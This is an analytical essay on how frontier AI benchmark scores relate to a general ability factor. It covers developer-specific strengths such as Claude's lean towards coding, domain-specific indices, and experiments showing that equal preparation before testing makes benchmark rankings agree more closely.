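| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench v4.0: 59% and 52% | AA-Briefcase: Fable 5.1 ahead |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Remote Labor Index: 41.3% and about 21% | AA-Briefcase: 1781 and 1796 |

The table includes these pairs because the tests rank the models in each pair differently, so it can't show how often that happens across agentic tests. But the pairs do show that no single agentic ability determines the order of leading models on every agentic test. In the first two pairs, Claude models do relatively better on office work and OpenAI's models on command-line work, which might suggest narrower group factors. The third pair doesn't fit this pattern, because both tests involve professional projects and both models come from the same developer.

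### Why the published scores can't settle it

The published scores don't allow the obvious next step, which is to correlate a general index with an agentic one, first across all models and then among the leaders. Artificial Analysis lists a general score for 83 configurations, but in early December its catalogue had no all-round agentic index, only separate indexes for coding agents and cyber defence.

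Using the general index as the non-agentic side of the comparison would also be a mistake, because most of it is agentic. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the version used in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels six of them agentic:

| Labelled agentic | Not labelled agentic |
|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | GDP.pdf (long documents) |
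| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | HLE-Diamond (academic questions) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | AA-Omniscience (factual recall) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | |
| CritPt v2 (physics problems with a code tool) | |

In June, by contrast, the index's three clearly agentic tests made up half its weight. A "general" index can therefore become more agentic from one version to the next, which will raise its agreement with agentic tests even if the models stay the same.

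A test can correlate with an average simply because the average includes it. If nine standardized tests were unrelated and equally weighted, each would still correlate with their average at 1/√9, or 0.33. That is more than the 0.20 that Zhu's benchmarks would show among the leaders if only the range had changed.

A fair comparison needs every leading model's score on all nine tests, with the six agentic tests kept separate from the other three. The three averages a, b and c could then be calculated directly. With only ten models, the results would still be imprecise. If two tests had an observed correlation of 0.20, the 95% interval would run from −0.49 to 0.74, which includes every value in the leaders' half of the first table. Averaging over the 15 pairs of agentic tests would improve precision, but by less than 15 independent samples would, because every pair uses the same ten models.

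## Explaining what makes similar models differ

When leading models have similar general ability, the repeatable differences among them could reflect which skills their developers chose to train. If so, a developer's models should keep the same strengths from one release to the next. Claude models have been relatively strong at coding and agentic work in several data sets since 2024, although only when those results are compared with their results on certain other tests. Some apparent specialization may also come from practice on a type of test. Giving small open models the same practice removes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but far less of it among models of the same size.

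### A second component with Claude at one end

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores using the five most similar cases. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark he listed a positive weight, as a general factor would. The second component was borderline under parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

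| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
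| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

The squared weights of a component add up to 1, and the four agentic benchmarks at the top contribute 0.54 of that. Burnham first read the component as skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said it was simply Claude. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest are all from OpenAI and include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component does not just rank models by strength.

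Five Claude releases in a row fall at the same end, as we would expect from specialization. But the method for filling in missing scores may exaggerate this consistency. If Claude models resemble one another, the method estimates each one's missing scores from the others' scores, which makes them look more alike than they are.

The component is also weak evidence for a general agentic ability. In BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor has agentic search and competition mathematics at one end and coding at the other. A dimension that groups abilities differently across data sets probably depends on which models and benchmarks each data set contains.

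### One deep ability or many trained ones

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what he calls the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but customers want models that do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

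Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Suppose that skills are entirely separate and that each developer spreads its budget across all of them. The developer with the largest budget then tends to lead on every test, and

score = loading × total investment + extra attention to that skill

This is the one-factor equation with investment in place of general ability. It produces the same positive correlations and large first component, so factor analysis can't show whether the factor is investment or general ability.

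When a developer trains one skill, the others also improve in the deep world but not in the contingent world. Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though he adds that such data could still be producing broad improvement.

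Neither point is decisive, because a model can be modestly better at one kind of work whether or not a general ability underlies its scores. Even if one does, each score also partly reflects something specific to that test.

Burnham suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data. If scores on those tasks still follow the general component, that is evidence for the deep world. This is hard to test because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. He also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make the best-known unusual tests a biased sample.

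The answer also affects forecasts. In the contingent world, developers have to invest in every gain on every benchmark, so broad progress continues only as long as they keep investing.

### Coding and science in 34 models

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, provides data for checking whether such leans persist. He collected scores on SWE-bench Verified (coding) and GPQA Diamond (science) for 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. The two scores correlate at 0.72, and the line that best predicts one from the other is

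GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

A positive residual means that a model is better at science than expected from its coding score. The average residual is +5.5 for Google's models, +3.1 for OpenAI's and −6.9 for Anthropic's, which on average lean towards coding.

These averages hide a change over time. The table lists the residuals roughly in order of release, leaving out preview, mini and Haiku models and one questionable entry. It includes two models from April 2026 that Amin did not use to fit the line.

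| Developer | First and last model | Residuals, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7 | −12.1, −10.3, −2.6, −0.9, +3.5, +2.9 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | −12.1, +4.9, +4.0, +6.4, +6.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | −9.8, +10.6, +5.8, +0.9, +2.6, +5.9, +6.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2.5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro | +11.2, +8.0, +2.2, −4.7, +2.3 |

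Google's models leaned towards science for four releases. Anthropic's models had leaned towards coding relative to science, but by 2026 its Opus models were slightly above the line. The first entries for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all strongly negative, and all three models predate their developers' reasoning models. Extended reasoning probably helps more with science questions than with coding tasks, so part of the apparent difference between developers may come from when each one adopted reasoning.

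Effort settings have a similar effect. GPT-5.4 has a residual of −1.8 at standard effort and +6.0 at the highest, a difference of 7.8 points, which is well over half the gap between the Google and Anthropic averages. But Amin lists the same coding score for both settings, so the difference may come from pairing a new science score with an old coding score.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's entry, which has the largest residual among the recent models (−13.1), is questionable. Amin reports that the top five coding models are within 1.3 points of one another on coding but 9.1 points apart on science. In his table, the five highest coding scores span only 0.9 points. The span reaches 1.3 only if Sonnet 4.6 is included, but its listed science score of 74.1% would widen the science gap to 20.2 points. Either the 1.3 and 9.1 figures describe different sets of models or the 74.1% is wrong. If Sonnet 4.6 belongs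 among the five and the 9.1 is right, its science score must be between 85.2% and 94.3%, and its residual between −2.0 and +7.1.

Even if both figures are correct, the contrast is less surprising than it looks, because choosing the top five models on coding guarantees that their coding scores are close. Science scores typically differ from the fitted line by 8.2 points, so five models with identical coding scores would, on average, span about 19 points in science. A spread of 9.1 points is therefore not evidence that coding and science scores are less closely related among frontier models.

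The correlation among the best coding models supports the same conclusion. Sixteen models in the March data score at least 74% on SWE-bench, counting GPT-5.4 once at its highest effort. Their coding scores are only about an eighth as spread out as those in the full set, which by itself would lower the correlation from 0.72 to about 0.13. The observed correlation is 0.20, or 0.48 without Sonnet 4.6. With so few models, both values are compatible with the same underlying relationship as in the full set, and one doubtful score accounts for most of the difference between them.

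Amin's theory warrants more caution than his data. He treats the regression line as a boundary between phases, as in physics, and calculates a threshold for science scores as the square root of the product of 0.513 and the coding score. A real boundary would not depend on the unit, but for a coding score of 80%, this formula gives a threshold of 64% if scores are entered as fractions and 6.4% if they are entered as percentages.

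He also splits each residual into parts due to pretraining, post-training and architecture. He attributes a shift to pretraining if it lasts and to post-training if it reverses. But he has no data on how the developers trained these models, and a developer could easily repeat a post-training choice in the next model or reverse a pretraining one. His example of a permanent shift is DeepSeek's move from +11.2 to −4.7, yet DeepSeek's next listed model is back at +2.3.

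### Indices for coding, mathematics and security

When a comparison uses only two tests, a strength in one can look like a weakness in the other. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* uses more benchmarks. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. A mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

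A model needs only two scores in a domain to get a mathematics or software index, so some estimates are much less certain than others. Epoch AI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contains almost none.

In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 2 points below its general score in software engineering, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 3 points above its own. Astra's mathematics and software scores differ by 6 points, which equals about five months of frontier progress at the recent rate. Kan and colleagues have a poor opinion of GPT-6.2 Astra's software engineering, which suggests that the weakness continued into the next release.

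The scale makes any one model's lean hard to interpret. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as in the general index, which removes any lean those two models had. This is an awkward choice for studying specialization, because a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at the top of Burnham's Claude component and GPT-5 is at the bottom. Suppose that, in software engineering, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is really 1 point better than its general score and GPT-5 is 1 point worse. Stretching the scale to put them back at 130 and 150 would give a model with a general score of 166 and no lean a software score of about 169.

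Comparing two models avoids most of this problem. Fable 5.1's lean towards software is 5 points greater than Astra's on the published scale, and correcting for those invented leans at the two fixed points would reduce the difference only to 4.7 points.

The indices also can't show whether coding has improved faster than mathematics, because Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. They can show whether a model's or family's score in a domain has moved from below its general score to above it.

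Claude's strength in coding seems to have lasted for more than two years, based on Burnham's component, the better-than-predicted coding scores that Ho and colleagues found, and Fable 5.1's software score taken together. Amin's data do not contradict this, because a developer can fix a weakness in science while its models remain stronger at coding than at mathematics or vision.

### Giving every model the same preparation

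A developer's models could consistently do better on certain tests because of something narrower than skill. Models trained on multiple-choice questions will do well on multiple-choice exams, even if they know no more than other models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from cheating because the model doesn't need to see the actual test questions.

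They studied 56 base models, which have had little or no training beyond predicting text. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To compare those trained before and after November 2023, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is training compute, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on the MMLU knowledge exam and 19 points on the GSM8K arithmetic test.

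They then trained all 56 models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this training, θ was small and not statistically significant. Older models improved far more than newer ones, which had probably already seen plenty of similar material.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to only some copies of the older models. This created a gap like the one between old and new models, which disappeared when they trained all the copies further. The other experiment varied the question format. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had a large advantage when the questions were multiple choice, but none when the researchers scored the likelihood of each possible answer. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when they dropped the multiple-choice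 format. Memorized test questions would not explain why format matters so much.

Equal preparation also changed how different developers' models compared. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better for their compute than Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia research models. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21.

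Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether benchmarks rank models more similarly when the models are equally prepared. They trained each of 61 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

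The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first-component share rose from 70% to 86%. Base models that predicted ordinary text better before this training also tended to rank higher on the benchmarks afterwards (average τ of 0.78), which suggests that the training revealed a difference that already existed.

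But the 61 models differ enormously in size. An appendix gives results for models of similar size and for the Yi family, whose members differ less than twofold in training compute.

| Models | τ before equal preparation | τ after |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 6 to 7 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |
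| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, equal preparation raised agreement only from about 60% of pairs to 64%, so unequal preparation explained only a small part of the disagreement between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues explain that removing differences in size removes the main difference between the models. This is restriction of range. For roughly bell-shaped scores, a τ of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of 0.93, and a τ of 0.28 to a correlation of 0.43. A single unchanged factor would produce this drop in correlation if u were about 0.24. These figures are rough because the groups are small, some with as few as five models, but they are the closest experimental match to the comparison among frontier models.

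### Whether this reaches frontier models and agents

Neither study covers closed frontier models. Outsiders would need to train such a model before testing it, and Zhang and colleagues note that some providers make this difficult. Many newer benchmarks also lack training material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that if a developer has trained on private data for a task, others may find it hard to prepare their models equally.

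*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) removes the need for a training set. The method first trains a model by reinforcement learning on one solved example, to teach it the format. It then trains the model on the unsolved test questions, rewarding answers that match the model's own most frequent answer. This raised the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, from 0.58 to 0.91.

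Extra training in mathematical reasoning gave versions of a base model an average lead of 27 points over the original on MATH500. Most of that lead vanished once every model went through the new procedure. However, models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage, so some training adds more than familiarity with a test.

The method is poorly suited to writing code, because correct programs can look different from one another, so a majority vote can't identify them. Wang and Heckel have not tried it on agentic tasks. The other two studies don't include such tasks either, so nobody has shown how much of a frontier model's lead on an agentic benchmark would remain if the models were equally prepared.

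Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a test given after equal preparation measures what a model could do with practice, which matters to someone who plans to train it further. But a company that buys access to a closed model gets the model as it is, so a model's current lead matters to that company even if a competitor could catch up with a month of training.

Developers have a reason to keep preparing for popular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, which means at least one developer could always gain by changing its strategy alone. Under mild conditions, giving every model the same training before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

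### Observations that would separate the accounts

The three accounts predict different results, although more than one of them can be partly true.

| Observation | One deep ability | Separately trained skills | Preparation for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's later releases | Leans come and go by chance | Leans last as long as its priorities | Leans last until popular tests change |
| The same kind of work in a new format | Order follows general ability | The specialist still leads | The lead shrinks |
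| Equal practice for every model | Order follows general ability | Some of the lead remains | The lead disappears |
| Training on one kind of agentic task | Other tests improve too | Only that kind of work improves | Mainly tests in the practised format improve |

Claude models are repeatedly strong in coding, which fits separately trained skills better than a single deep ability with random error. Preparation for the tests could also explain the pattern, since coding benchmarks have formats and scaffolds that a developer can practise. The best experiments favour preparation, but they used small open models and mostly multiple-choice exams. A deep ability remains a good explanation for why strong models beat weak ones on nearly everything, but it can't by itself explain why one developer's models are repeatedly relatively strong in the same area.

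The most informative experiment would train a model on one kind of agentic task and test it on other kinds of tasks. Suppose training on command-line tasks raises the score on new command-line tasks by 10 points, and all the tests respond equally to the abilities behind them. If the training raised one general ability, scores on customer-service tasks and mathematics exams should also rise by about 10 points. If it raised an ability shared only by agentic tasks, which a group factor would represent, the customer-service score should rise and the mathematics score should stay the same. If the skills are separate, neither score should change.

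*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) shows what such a test requires. The training set has 1,535 command-line tasks. The evaluation benchmarks include command-line work, business automation, customer service, mathematics and ciphers, so their results can distinguish all three outcomes. The researchers also checked the training tasks against 3,251 evaluation items for copies and close paraphrases.

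Checking for copies doesn't rule out familiarity with the format, because two agentic benchmarks can share a scaffold or a way of calling tools. If a model learns to call tools correctly, its scores could rise on many agentic tests without any improvement in planning or judgement. Running the tests again with an unfamiliar scaffold would help to distinguish these causes, since a gain that disappears would have come mostly from familiarity with the format.

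Results from a small model might not apply to a frontier model either. A weak agent may fail at every kind of task for the same simple reason, such as losing track of its instructions, so fixing that fault would raise every agentic score. A leading model has probably overcome such faults already, and further training might improve its performance only on the kind of work the training covers. Developers could test this by publishing a frontier model's scores on the same tests before and after a stage of training that covers only one kind of agentic work.
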